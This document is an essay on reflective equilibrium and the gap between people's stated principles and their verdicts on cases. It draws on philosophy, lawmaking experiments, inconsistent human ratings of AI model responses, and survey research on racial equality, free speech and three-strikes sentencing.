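The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in a 1955 book about logic. We justify a particular inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. Goodman thought this circle was harmless. We change a rule if it allows an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up.

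Rawls had proposed something similar for ethics in 1951. He started from the judgments that reasonable, well-informed people make about real conflicts when they are calm and have nothing to gain, and looked for principles that would account for those judgments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called the goal reflective equilibrium and stressed that the judgments can be revised as well as the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as a formal expression of standard practice in moral and political philosophy.

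A person first sets aside judgments she made in haste, in anger or in her own interest. She then looks for principles that fit the rest. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until nothing needs changing.

Suppose Dana starts with the principle that lying is never justified. She also thinks she was right to praise her friend's dull wedding speech, and right to tell her cousin Max that his weak job application was excellent. Both lies violate her principle. She is surer about the speech than about the principle, and decides that lie was acceptable because the speech was over and the truth could only have hurt. She narrows her principle: lying is wrong unless the truth would be of no use to the other person. The lie to Max still violates it, because he had two days left to improve his application. Dana could add another exception,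 but she can't think of one she would accept from anybody else. She also remembers that she was late for dinner and wanted to avoid an argument, so she gives up her view that she was right to lie to him.

Dana's principle and verdicts now fit together, a state philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the principles at this stage to a grammar that describes how someone speaks. They describe her moral outlook without showing that it is good. In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels argued for a wide equilibrium, in which a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories about people and society. Dana might come across the argument that nobody can learn anything from praise from someone who praises everything. This gives her a reason to reconsider the wedding lie that doesn't depend on how she feels about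 it, and she may decide she should have found something true to compliment.

### Does the method only tidy up prejudice?

Singer objected in 1974 that many common moral judgments are left over from abandoned religious beliefs, or from customs that suited long-gone societies. He saw no reason to test a moral theory against them. The philosopher Richard Brandt added that making beliefs consistent doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible to begin with, since a novel can be consistent too. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* mentions the related complaint that the method is "reprehensibly conservative".

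Wide equilibrium solves part of this problem. Suppose a man thinks that jobs should go to the best candidates and that women shouldn't be judges, because he believes women are too emotional to be impartial. He could keep both views in a narrow equilibrium, but in a wide one he has to look at the evidence about women's judgment, and if he is honest he will probably give up his view about women judges. But someone who thinks women should obey men, and doesn't base this on any factual claim, may keep his view. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this point in 2010 with the example of a person who is firmly convinced that we ought to kill someone at random now and then, and who could still reach a perfectly good equilibrium.

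This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the method will lead to moral truth, but less of one for a pollster, who can report people's prejudices without endorsing them.

Singer also complained that people with different starting judgments would end up with different principles. Rawls had allowed for this, and didn't assume that there was only one equilibrium. Differences between people are part of what a researcher studying the public's values wants to measure. She would have more reason to worry if the same person could reach two different equilibria. If Dana had thought about Max first, she might have dropped that verdict at once, because her principle condemned the lie and she had told it to avoid an argument. She would then have been more confident that "lying is never justified" when she considered the wedding speech, and might have dropped that verdict as well. She would be just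 as consistent, but with a much stricter principle. Researchers could find out how often this happens by giving people the same cases in different orders.

### Courts and legislatures make different mistakes

Mutual correction works best if principles and verdicts go wrong in different ways. Lawmaking is comparable because courts make rules while deciding particular disputes, whereas legislatures make them in general terms. Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), agrees with much of Schauer's criticism of courts and adds to it. He describes an experiment in which people set compensation for the death of a pilot who survived a plane crash but died of cold while walking towards a town. They were willing to award more if he had walked ninety-nine miles than if he had walked one, presumably because it was easier to imagine him surviving. Rachlinski doubts that any legislature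 would adopt such a rule. In another experiment, people who judged a single case set higher punitive damages for an outrageous fraud than for a reckless physical injury, but those who saw both cases together set higher damages for the injury.

Legislatures have their own weaknesses, including a tendency to see a problem from one side. If a legislature considers banning low introductory rates on credit cards, consumers stand to gain and businesses to lose. By contrast, courts would also hear disputes in which a business was trying to collect from a customer. People generally care more about a loss than an equal gain, so it can matter who seems to be losing.

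Legislatures can also fit a rule too closely to one event. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, and Congress passed a law about abandoned waste sites. The law suited Love Canal, where one company had dumped the waste and could afford to pay, and where many families lived nearby. At other sites, it made the surviving companies pay for the insolvent ones and required empty land to be cleaned to residential standards. But this is an odd example of the dangers of general lawmaking, because Congress was generalising from a striking case, just as Schauer says judges do.

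Rachlinski has better evidence that concrete details can help people think. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, F, 3 and 8, and people must say which two to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. The answer is E and 8, but fewer than 25 percent of people solve abstract versions of the puzzle. About 75 percent succeed when the cards become four customers in a bar and the rule concerns under-age drinking, although the logic is the same. However, moral questions often lack the agreed answer that a logic puzzle has.

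He concludes that neither way of making law is better overall. He would give legislatures the slow problems that researchers have studied at length, such as tobacco, and leave more of the sudden disasters to courts, which is roughly the opposite of current practice. His examples suggest that general rules and decisions about cases could each expose errors in the other, though they don't show which institution makes more mistakes.

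One experiment he reports is awkward for reflective equilibrium. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon gave people a libel case about a message on an internet bulletin board and asked, among other things, whether such a board was like a newspaper. People who read good things about the defendant's character tended to find in his favour. They also shifted towards whichever view of bulletin boards supported their verdict. Their general view and their verdict fitted each other, but irrelevant information about the defendant's character had influenced both.

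### Preferences made on the spot

Such results suggest that people sometimes work out what they think only when asked. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) draws on two decades of research to argue that this is common. The standard evidence comes from comparing choices with prices. On average, a near-certain $4 and a one-in-four chance of $16 are worth about the same. Offered two bets like these, many people choose the safe one but would demand a higher price to sell the risky one. They seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the $16 when naming a price. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if equivalent ways of asking about it produce different rankings. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like something an architect designs than something an archaeologist uncovers.

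We can't apply this directly to principles and cases. Choosing between bets and pricing them are two ways of asking which bet someone prefers, so the answers should match. A case, however, usually adds facts that may rightly change someone's answer.

Stanley Feldman and John Zaller's 1992 study of American attitudes to the welfare state offers a less drastic explanation. They used interviews that asked people about government services and help for the poor, and what came to mind as they thought about these questions. Many people mentioned considerations on both sides, such as that people should look after themselves and that a decent society helps those in need. Supporters of welfare programmes were more conflicted than opponents, because many of them shared the opponents' belief in self-reliance and limited government. People like this are ambivalent, which is different from having no opinion.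 They have reasons they care about but no fixed view of how those reasons add up, so their answer depends on which ones the question brings to mind.

Suppose, for example, that a woman has ten considerations about welfare, six in favour of helping people and four in favour of self-reliance, and answers with whichever comes to mind first. If all ten are equally likely to come first, she will support a programme 60 percent of the time. Suppose a question about "big government" then makes each of the four self-reliance considerations twice as likely to come first as each of the others. Her support falls to six in fourteen, or about 43 percent, although she hasn't changed her mind. This could help explain why so many Americans dislike big government but like its programmes. A researcher could still learn something stable about her by asking the question in several ways and reporting the mix of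 answers.

### Inconsistent ratings of AI models

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the ratings that AI developers use to train language models. They sort responses into four types:

- non-attitudes, where the rater has no opinion
- constructed preferences, which the rater puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time
- measurement artifacts, which come from faults in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task
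- genuine preferences, which reflect something the rater values, even if she is still unsure about it.

They looked for these types in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, people rate a model's responses in conversation. The researchers found 44 instances where someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a model's refusal to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

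These proportions are weak evidence of how often people lack values. The researchers selected only inconsistent ratings and classified them partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude. Only four of the 44 involved a moral or political question, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes.

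The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be for a model to help with various requests. It includes three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. Raters scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

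PluriHarms also found that removing the most inconsistent raters flips 18.6 percent of majority harm judgments, but this finding uses a different measure of consistency. The researchers compared how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random selections of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters by this measure gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the overall results stricter.

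But people can give varied scores within a theme without being inconsistent. Someone might think it harmless to ask how a school records grades and very harmful to ask for a particular child's records. So the 18.6 percent is not strong evidence that the excluded raters had unstable values. In the paper's simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of raters flips 17 majority judgments and using only the less consistent half flips 11, but the paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent. The researchers acknowledge that no one yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce a better model.

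Ghafouri and colleagues are suspicious of principles too. Most people will agree that an AI model should "respect autonomy", perhaps without having thought about it. The researchers regard "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, but suggest that people may respond to them differently. The equivalence is doubtful, since honesty might require a model to volunteer a fact it could withhold without deceiving anyone. The researchers ran no experiment on principles, so this part of their argument is conjecture.

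### What each position predicts

If principles and verdicts are both evidence of what a person values, people who see their conflicting answers side by side should usually be able to resolve the conflict, sometimes by changing the principle and sometimes by changing the verdict. If they almost always gave up the verdict, that would favour asking for principles, and the reverse would favour asking about cases. Their revised answers should still hold a few weeks later and should predict their verdicts on new cases. The order in which they considered the cases shouldn't make much difference.

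People who construct their answers may resolve the conflict just as easily, because most of us like to seem consistent. So a gap that closes when people notice it is weak evidence for either position. But if people construct their answers, those answers should depend heavily on wording and order, and the gap should tend to return when someone later asks the questions separately. Rewording a question without adding any relevant fact should be enough to widen the gap or even reverse it.

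If the gap comes from ambivalence, a person asked what came to mind should mention different considerations for the principle than for the case, and these considerations should predict her answers. People whose considerations all favor the same side should show little or no gap between their two answers.

Whether people already hold a view or construct one when asked may vary by subject. Dana could have a settled view about lying to friends and none about how a language model should discuss Kanye West. Where people construct their answers, a researcher can't defend her choice of question by saying it gets closer to what they really value. She needs another reason, such as that the question resembles the decision the answers will inform.

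## Does opposing a policy contradict the principle behind it? Evidence on racial equality

During the twentieth century, almost all white Americans came to accept racial equality in principle, but far fewer supported government measures to bring it about. Researchers call this the principle–implementation gap. People are less likely to be making up their answers on the spot here, because Americans have had decades to form opinions about racial equality. Some researchers think the gap shows that white support for equality was never very sincere, while others think people can want equality and still object to particular policies.

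### The American record

The sociologists Howard Schuman, Charlotte Steeh, Lawrence Bobo and Maria Krysan put together the main record in their book *Racial Attitudes in America*, which follows questions that national surveys have repeated since the 1940s. Bobo (2001), in *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century*, gives the wording of many of them. Shortened, the most useful pairs are these:

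| Subject | Principle | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Should white and black students go to the same schools or separate ones? | Should the federal government see to it that they go to the same schools, or stay out? |
| Housing | Do white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods? | Would you vote for a law letting owners refuse to sell to black buyers, or for one forbidding it? |
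| Jobs | Should black people have as good a chance as white people, or should white people come first? | Should the federal government see that black people get fair treatment, or leave it to states and communities? |

In the early 1940s, 68 percent of white respondents wanted separate schools and 54 percent wanted white people to have preference in jobs. By 1995, 96 percent wanted the same schools for everyone. HumanProgress, citing researchers at the University of Illinois, reports that support for equal chances in jobs rose from 45 percent in 1944 to 97 percent in 1972, after which national surveys dropped the question. White people were slower to accept equality in their private lives. In 1990, one in five still supported laws against marriage between black and white people.

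Government action on open housing was never as popular as the principle. *Public Policy and Patterns of Residential Segregation* cites a 1986 study in which over 90 percent of respondents accepted the principle, but support for government programmes to achieve it peaked at 46 percent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44 percent accepted the principle without supporting the programmes. Support later passed that peak, and by the mid-1990s most white respondents to the General Social Survey favoured the law against discrimination in house sales.

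Other measures did not gain support in the same way. Krysan and Moberg (2016), in *A Portrait of African American and White Racial Attitudes*, report that white support for preferential treatment in jobs and for spending on programmes for black Americans peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, then was low and roughly flat from the 1980s onwards. The parties have since moved apart. *The Polarization of White Racial Attitudes and Support for Racial Equality* finds that white Democrats' support for such policies has recently risen markedly, at times to nearly the level among black Americans, although white Democrats still oppose some measures.

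Part of the gap arises because the questions about schools and jobs each ask about both a goal and who should pursue it. Someone who wants fair treatment in jobs but thinks her state, not the federal government, should enforce it has to choose the answer that researchers count as opposition.

In 1978, the sociologist Mary Jackman compared answers to general and applied questions about integration in national surveys from 1964 to 1972. She found that well-educated white people were more likely than others to support integration in general but no more likely to support applying it. This suggested that education taught people the right thing to say. Michael Margolis and Khondaker Haque replied in 1981 that her applied questions might be measuring fear of government instead. In *Education and Intergroup Attitudes* (1984), Jackman and Muha rejected the views that education makes people more tolerant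 or only superficially so. They argued instead that educated members of a dominant group are better at defending its position.

### Why people might accept equality and oppose the measures

According to Federico and Sidanius, researchers agree that the gap exists but disagree sharply about its source. The simplest explanation is that people say they support equality when they don't, because admitting it would be embarrassing. Krysan and Moberg warn that white people's answers may have changed partly because they know what they are supposed to tell an interviewer. If so, more of them should express prejudice when nobody can tell how they answered, and those who endorse equality should do little for it even when helping requires no sacrifice.

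A second group of researchers, including the psychologist David Sears, attribute opposition to these policies to racial resentment, sometimes called symbolic racism. On their account, many white people no longer believe that black people are inferior by birth, but do think that black people don't work hard enough and demand too much. If so, the same programme should get less support when its beneficiaries are black, especially from people who score high on resentment. Critics object to the usual measure of resentment because people who oppose favours for any group would also agree with some of its statements, such as that black people should work their way up "without any special favors".

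Bobo has argued that when white people oppose policies for racial equality, they are often defending their group's position. They need not dislike black people to oppose a policy that would mean white people losing jobs, school places or control of a neighbourhood. Opposition should therefore grow with what white people stand to lose, and it does seem to grow with the number of black people involved. About 90 percent of white people would accept one black household of similar education and income moving into the neighbourhood, but only 48 percent would accept large numbers of black people moving in. Prejudice could also explain this, since a prejudiced person might put up with one black neighbour.

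The political scientist Paul Sniderman and his colleagues are more inclined to believe the reasons opponents give. They think many opponents of these policies dislike government coercion, or think the government should treat individuals alike whatever their race. If they are right, these opponents should also oppose similar measures for other groups and be more willing to accept measures that don't involve preferences. Bobo reports that most white people support training and outreach for minorities, that fewer support hiring preferences, and that both white and black Americans reject quotas. Black Americans' rejection of quotas is good evidence that some opposition has nothing to do with protecting white advantages. White support for training is weaker evidence, because training disadvantages white applicants less than a hiring preference does.

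People may also disagree about the facts. In a 1995 poll that Bobo cites, 88 percent of black respondents but only 47 percent of white respondents thought the police treated black people unfairly. Krysan and Moberg find that white people's support for policies to help black Americans depends closely on whether they think discrimination still holds black people back, and that fewer white people thought it did than in the past. A person who thinks employers already treat everyone fairly has no reason to want a programme to make them do it. She may be badly mistaken, perhaps partly because of prejudice, but her opinion of the programme follows from her principle and her view of the facts.

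Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* (2024), which uses interviews up to March 2024, finds that Americans' views of racial inequality and discrimination changed dramatically during Donald Trump's first presidency. White Democrats' growing support for racial policies may reflect these changing views, though their party's leaders were also changing their positions.

### Experiments that change who benefits

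Surveys alone have not settled the dispute. According to Bobo, Sears and his colleagues concluded from four surveys in a 1997 paper that racism was the main source of white opposition, while Sniderman and Edward Carmines, who had built experiments into large surveys, concluded the same year that it was not. A correlation between resentment and opposition to a policy doesn't show which causes the other. In one of Sniderman's experiments, white people who had just answered a question about affirmative action were more likely to call black people irresponsible, so disliking the policy seems to have made them think worse of the people it was meant to help.

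James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens used a 1991 survey to test for lip service. Interviewers read out a list of things that might make people angry, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked how many of them did, but not which ones. A randomly chosen group heard one more item, a black family moving in next door. Among white southerners, the average count was 0.42 higher in that group, so about 42 percent of them were angry at the idea of black neighbours. The figure was much lower outside the South. Some professed acceptance was clearly insincere, but not enough to explain a national gap as large as the one surveys had found.

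Other researchers have kept a programme the same and changed who it is for. In the 1990 General Social Survey, interviewers asked half the sample about measures such as scholarships for black students, and the other half about similar measures for the poor. White respondents were more favourable to the measures for the poor. Resentment could explain this difference, but so could an objection to using race to decide who gets help.

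Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy separated these possibilities better in 2005 by including programmes for white students. They asked white residents of New York State about a college scholarship, and varied the race and class of the recipients. Resentful liberals were especially opposed to scholarships for black students, while resentful conservatives tended to oppose the scholarship whoever it was for. The resentment questions therefore seem to measure prejudice in liberals, and something closer to a general dislike of such programmes in conservatives. If so, Sears and Sniderman are both right about some of the people they study.

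Sniderman had found a similar pattern when he asked about individuals. Respondents heard about a worker who had lost his job, with his race and other details varied at random, and said how much government help he should get. Conservatives were no less generous to a black worker than to a white one, and were more generous to him if the description called him dependable. This is evidence against the idea that conservatives oppose anything that helps black people. But the description may have kept a stereotype from influencing them, and a policy for a whole group doesn't describe each member.

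An experiment by Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley, which Bobo summarises, suggests that such details matter. In a 1994 survey in Lexington, Kentucky, white people who held negative stereotypes of black people reacted much more harshly to a black man suspected of carjacking. The same stereotypes made little difference when the suspect was a black executive accused of embezzlement. They were also related to support for harsher punishment but not to views on preventing crime. A person's stereotypes may therefore influence her view of one measure and hardly affect her view of another, so it is too simple to ask whether prejudice explains opposition to "racial policy" as a whole.

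### What contact does in South Africa

Most of this research asks white Americans about policies for black Americans. South Africa is an interesting comparison because white people are a minority and because, after apartheid, the government adopted policies to undo decades of legal discrimination. Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux (2007), in *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, surveyed 1,917 white and black South Africans by dialling telephone numbers at random. Many studies had found that friendly contact between groups reduces prejudice, so they wanted to know whether contact would also narrow the gap between principle and policy.

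They found "a stubborn core of resistance" among white respondents to policies meant to correct the injustices of apartheid. White respondents who had more or better contact with black people were more supportive of these policies, but black respondents who reported more favourable contact with white people were less supportive. Contact may have persuaded some black people that white people would treat them fairly without such policies.

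This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that prejudice is the whole problem. If contact has these effects, it narrows the gap among white people by making them more willing to support redress, but it also makes the people with most to gain less likely to ask for it. The survey cannot show that contact had either effect, because white people who already favoured redress may have been more likely to make black friends. In *Challenging the Stubborn Core of Opposition to Equality*, Dixon, Durrheim and colleagues surveyed 794 white South Africans and again found that those with more frequent and better contact supported redress more, but this later survey could not show which caused which either.

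In *The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Towards Racial Equality*, Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017) draw on the South African research to criticise the field. They want researchers to stop concentrating on white Americans, to study how the views of advantaged and disadvantaged groups affect each other, and to pay more attention to how ordinary people explain and justify the gap. They also argue that researchers have relied too much on prejudice as the explanation, and therefore on reducing prejudice as the remedy, without asking how a society changes when most people accept the goal but reject the means.

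Asking people to explain their own answers is especially sensible. A respondent who opposes a policy might think it is unfair, that it won't work or that the problem is already solved, and most surveys record the same answer for all three. The reason respondents give may be an excuse, but a researcher can test it. If they say a hiring preference is unfair because it ignores merit, the researcher can ask what they think of giving jobs to the children of existing employees.

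### Diversity in principle, in policy and in the family

Many American institutions now talk about diversity as well as equality. Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann, in *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes*, published in 2024, use a survey of 2,521 Americans from 2014. They gave each respondent three scores from 0 to 15, one for supporting diversity in principle, one for supporting related policies, and one for approving of a child's marriage to someone from another group. The averages were 12.06, 5.25 and 5.44. The average gap between principle and policy was 6.80 points, and it was wide in every group:

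| Group | Average gap between principle and policy |
|---|---|
| White respondents | 7.45 |
| Hispanic respondents | 6.40 |
| Black respondents | 4.66 |
| Strongest Republicans | 8.02 |
| Strongest Democrats | 5.77 |

The scoring makes the gaps look larger than they are. For each of five groups, such as Muslims or recent immigrants, respondents said whether they would approve, disapprove or feel that it made no difference if their child married a member. Approval earned three points, "no difference" one and disapproval none. A mother who doesn't care about the background of her child's spouse therefore gets 5 out of 15, which is the median score. Rajasekar and colleagues count her as falling well short of her principles, although many people would say she had lived up to them.

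The policy score has a similar fault. One statement used to measure principles is that everyone should be treated equally, and one used to measure policy support is that preferential treatment for minorities violates equal opportunity. Someone who agrees strongly with both gets full marks for principle and none for policy, so her consistent view adds three points to the gap. People with no opinion on affirmative action also score zero, the same as its opponents. We can therefore learn little from the size of the average gap. Differences between groups are more informative because everyone's policy answers were scored the same way. These differences suggest that the gap is not confined to white people or Republicans.

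People's reasons for valuing diversity may matter more than how strongly they say they value it. Bowman Williams and Cox (2020), in *The New Principle-Practice Gap*, asked people why diversity at work was important and gave them workplace decisions to make, such as whom to promote. Many praised diversity but then did nothing to support it. This gap was wider among those who valued diversity because it improves results, while those who cited inequality at work were more likely to take action such as promoting a black man. Those who valued diversity for its results may still have been sincere, since they had no reason to promote a black candidate unless they thought doing so would improve results.

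### Equality for all groups, but more for some

In the American surveys, people mostly accept a goal but reject a means of achieving it. British researchers have studied whether people apply the goal itself to every group. In *Equality Hypocrisy, Inconsistency, and Prejudice*, Abrams, Houston and colleagues report a 2005 survey of 2,895 adults in Britain. Of these, 84 percent agreed that there should be equality for all groups. The interviewers also asked how important it was to satisfy the particular wishes of six groups. Fewer than 65 percent thought this was quite or very important for black people, fewer than 60 percent for Muslims and fewer than 50 percent for gay people.

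Satisfying a group's wishes is not the same as treating it equally, so a person could believe in equality and still think that nobody's special wishes matter much. But she would then give every group a low rating, and on average people didn't. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the wishes of women, disabled people and people over 70 at 4.16, and those of black people, Muslims and gay people at 3.59. Abrams and colleagues had predicted this difference, expecting people to be kinder to groups they see as friendly but in need of help than to groups they see as competitors or a threat.

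The principle does seem to make some difference. Among people who agreed with equality for all, ratings of the two sets of groups differed by 0.53 points, compared with 0.84 among everyone else. This suggests that their support for the principle is at least partly sincere, unless they were also trying harder to look good. Yet even those who strongly agreed with it rated the wishes of the first three groups as more important. They showed no clear preference when asked how comfortable they would be with a boss from a given group.

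The survey also asked whether attempts to give certain groups equal employment opportunities had gone too far, and 22 percent said they had for Muslims. Somebody who believes in equality for all could still give this answer, because the question was about the attempts rather than equal opportunities themselves. Some respondents may have thought, rightly or wrongly, that employers had begun to favour Muslims.

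### Which answers contradict each other

Suppose Ruth, a white American, says that black people should have as good a chance as anyone of getting any job. If she opposes hiring preferences because they give some applicants a better chance than others, she is applying her principle. Supporters of preferences can reply that black applicants start with a worse chance and that preferences only correct this. They and Ruth disagree about what an equal chance is, and probably about how common discrimination is, but Ruth has not contradicted herself.

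If Ruth wants the federal government to leave fair treatment in jobs to the states, her disagreement is about means. A researcher could ask what she would want if her state did nothing. She might still oppose federal action because limited government matters more to her, which is consistent if she holds equal chances as a principle that others can outweigh. But if she also opposes state laws, voluntary outreach and free training, and admits that employers discriminate, it becomes hard to believe that she values equal chances at all.

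It is harder to say whether answers to the housing questions contradict each other. Ruth could deny that white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhood, and still vote to let each owner refuse a black buyer. Strictly, these answers are consistent, because the first is about what neighbours may do together and the second is about what one owner may do with his own house. But if every owner on her street refused, black people would be kept out, which is the result she had just rejected. She may never have compared the two answers, and she might change one if somebody pointed this out.

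Ruth does contradict her belief in equal treatment if she supports a scholarship for poor white students, opposes the same scholarship for poor black students, and can't name a relevant difference between them. The scholarship experiments suggest that some people would do this, but they can't show who, because each participant was asked about only one of the scholarships. In the British survey, interviewers asked everyone about the wishes of all six groups. People could easily have made their answers match, but many rated some groups' wishes as more important than others'. Perhaps they thought disabled people's wishes were more urgent than gay people's. If so, the next step would have been to ask them why.

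## Does the gap run in one direction? Evidence on civil liberties and punishment

In the studies of race, people usually sounded more liberal about the principle than about the measures meant to carry it out, and research on free speech shows a similar pattern. But Americans often become more lenient when asked about particular offenders rather than crime in general, and many who dislike big government approve of most of what it does. Researchers therefore can't treat principles on every subject as a flattering picture of what people value and discount them a little.

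### Democracy in two cities

Political theorists had often claimed, without much evidence, that a democracy needs nearly everyone to agree on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested this in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* by interviewing a random 1 percent of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Both are university towns, so the sample was unusually well educated, and Prothro and Grigg expected this to make agreement easier to find.

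People first heard five general statements. One was that democracy is the best form of government, and two were about majority rule, including "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy". The other two said that minorities should be free to criticise majority decisions and to try to win the majority over. Agreement ranged from 94.7 to 98.0 percent and hardly varied with education, income or party.

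Prothro and Grigg then put ten specific statements, each of which they thought had one right answer for anybody who accepted the general ones.

| Statement, shortened | Answer they counted as democratic | Where most people gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote on tax-supported projects | Disagree | Both cities |
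| White people should keep a legally elected black mayor out of office | Disagree | Neither |
| People should keep a legally elected Communist mayor out of office | Disagree | Both cities |
| The American Medical Association may get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both cities |
| A person may make a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Neither |
| A person may make a speech for government ownership of railroads and big industries | Agree | Neither |
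| A Communist may make a speech for Communism | Agree | Tallahassee |
| A black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Neither |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Both cities |

Agreement did not reach 90 percent on any of the ten statements in either city. Most people in both cities would have barred a Communist from running for mayor, so at least 44 percent of the whole sample must have taken that position while also agreeing that minorities should be free to try to win over the majority.

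Well-educated people gave more democratic answers to every specific statement, but even they were far from unanimous. Among them, 75.8 percent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-supported projects. Prothro and Grigg point out that this contradicts the statement about every citizen having an equal chance, because people who pay no tax are citizens too. They add that restricting the vote might still be good policy. If so, the principle needed an exception that hardly anyone had asked for.

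Other items are less convincing. The general statement about minorities omits the word "all", so some people may have agreed with it while allowing for exceptions, as they would agree that dogs have four legs. The item about doctors is worse. Someone might object to a medical association organising a bloc vote because it would give doctors more than an equal chance to influence policy, yet Prothro and Grigg would have counted her answer as undemocratic.

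### Activists and everyone else

In *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, McClosky (1964) found a similar pattern nationally. He compared about 1,500 members of the public with about 3,000 political activists who had attended the 1956 party conventions. About 89 percent of each group believed in free speech for all, whatever their views. But the groups differed on a more specific question, with 50 percent of the public and 18 percent of the activists agreeing that a book with wrong political views didn't deserve to be published.

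Some political scientists took these results to mean that ordinary people were only superficially committed to democracy, and that letting them participate much more would be dangerous. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, criticizes both studies for supporting this conclusion. He argues that the questionnaires were carelessly written and relied on a narrow conception of democracy that ignored its history. The item about doctors supports his first point. But careless wording can't easily explain why half the public would have stopped a book from being published because of its political views.

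The conclusion about participation is also doubtful because people sometimes behaved more tolerantly than they answered. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said a black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months earlier, a black candidate had campaigned actively for the office, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them. So answers to specific questions aren't necessarily a better guide to what people will do than answers to general ones, even if they reveal something the general answers hide.

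The ten specific statements are also narrow rules rather than full cases, so we can't tell whether the people who would bar Communists from running for mayor would still bar a Communist they had known for years as the local chemist.

### Which speaker?

How far support for free speech falls between the general principle and a specific case depends heavily on who wants to speak. In Ann Arbor, more than 90 percent of well-educated respondents would have allowed a speech about government ownership of railroads and industry. Agreement would presumably have been even higher for an uncontroversial speech, such as one about road repairs, leaving no gap between principle and case.

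A more recent poll shows how much the speaker matters. The Argument's *16 thoughts on our free-speech poll* reports that just over 53 percent of respondents would allow the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu to speak on a university campus, and 41 percent would allow a Palestinian activist who calls for the abolition of Israel. About 34 percent would allow neither, and 12.4 percent would allow the activist but not Netanyahu. These figures imply that roughly 29 percent would allow both and 25 percent only Netanyahu, so more than a third would allow one speaker but not the other.

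Someone in that group might have a consistent reason, such as a rule against inviting politicians, but she can't be letting everyone speak regardless of their views. Among the youngest respondents the order was reversed, with 40 percent for Netanyahu and 50 percent for the activist. A pollster who used only one of these speakers to test support for free speech would get a misleading comparison between young and old.

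### Three strikes in general and in particular

In the 1990s, American states began passing three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences, often life imprisonment, on repeat offenders. Politicians defended these laws by citing polls that seemed to show wide public support. Applegate, Cullen and colleagues (1996) tested that support in *Assessing Public Support for Three-Strikes-and-You're-Out Laws*. In 1995 they mailed a survey to 400 residents of Hamilton County, Ohio, which includes Cincinnati, and received 237 replies. The survey asked about a law that would imprison people for life after a third felony conviction, and also described particular offenders to whom it would apply.

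According to a review that Francis Cullen and two colleagues published in 2000, about 88 percent of respondents supported the law in general, but they chose a life sentence only about 17 percent of the time when they had to sentence the offenders described to them. The survey covered one county, and four in ten of the people sampled didn't reply, but it seems unlikely that either fact could produce a difference of 71 percentage points.

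A supporter of the law could defend both answers. She may think that burglars deserve less than life and still want a fixed rule, because it deters people or because she distrusts judges. This defence probably doesn't fit most of the respondents, because Applegate and colleagues also found them willing to make exceptions. The researchers conclude that the public would back a law that covered only the most serious offenders and allowed some flexibility. That seems a fair reading. A legislator who had seen only the answer to the general question would have passed a much harsher law.

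California's voters later made a similar correction. In 1994, 72 percent of them approved a law under which any third felony could bring 25 years to life if the first two had been serious or violent. One man received that sentence for stealing three golf clubs. In 2004 a proposal to narrow the law lost after late advertisements showed photographs of violent criminals who might be released. In 2012, 69 percent voted to reserve the life sentence mostly for people whose third offence was also serious or violent. By then voters knew more about cases like the golf clubs, but crime had also fallen a great deal.

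### When cases make people harsher

Considering an individual can make people harsher as well as more lenient. In the spring of 2001 about two-thirds of Americans told Gallup that they favoured the death penalty for murder, but 81 percent wanted the government to execute Timothy McVeigh, who had killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City. Some people who opposed the death penalty in general evidently made an exception for him. Laboratory studies of moral responsibility have also found that people can be harsher about a concrete crime than about wrongdoing in the abstract.

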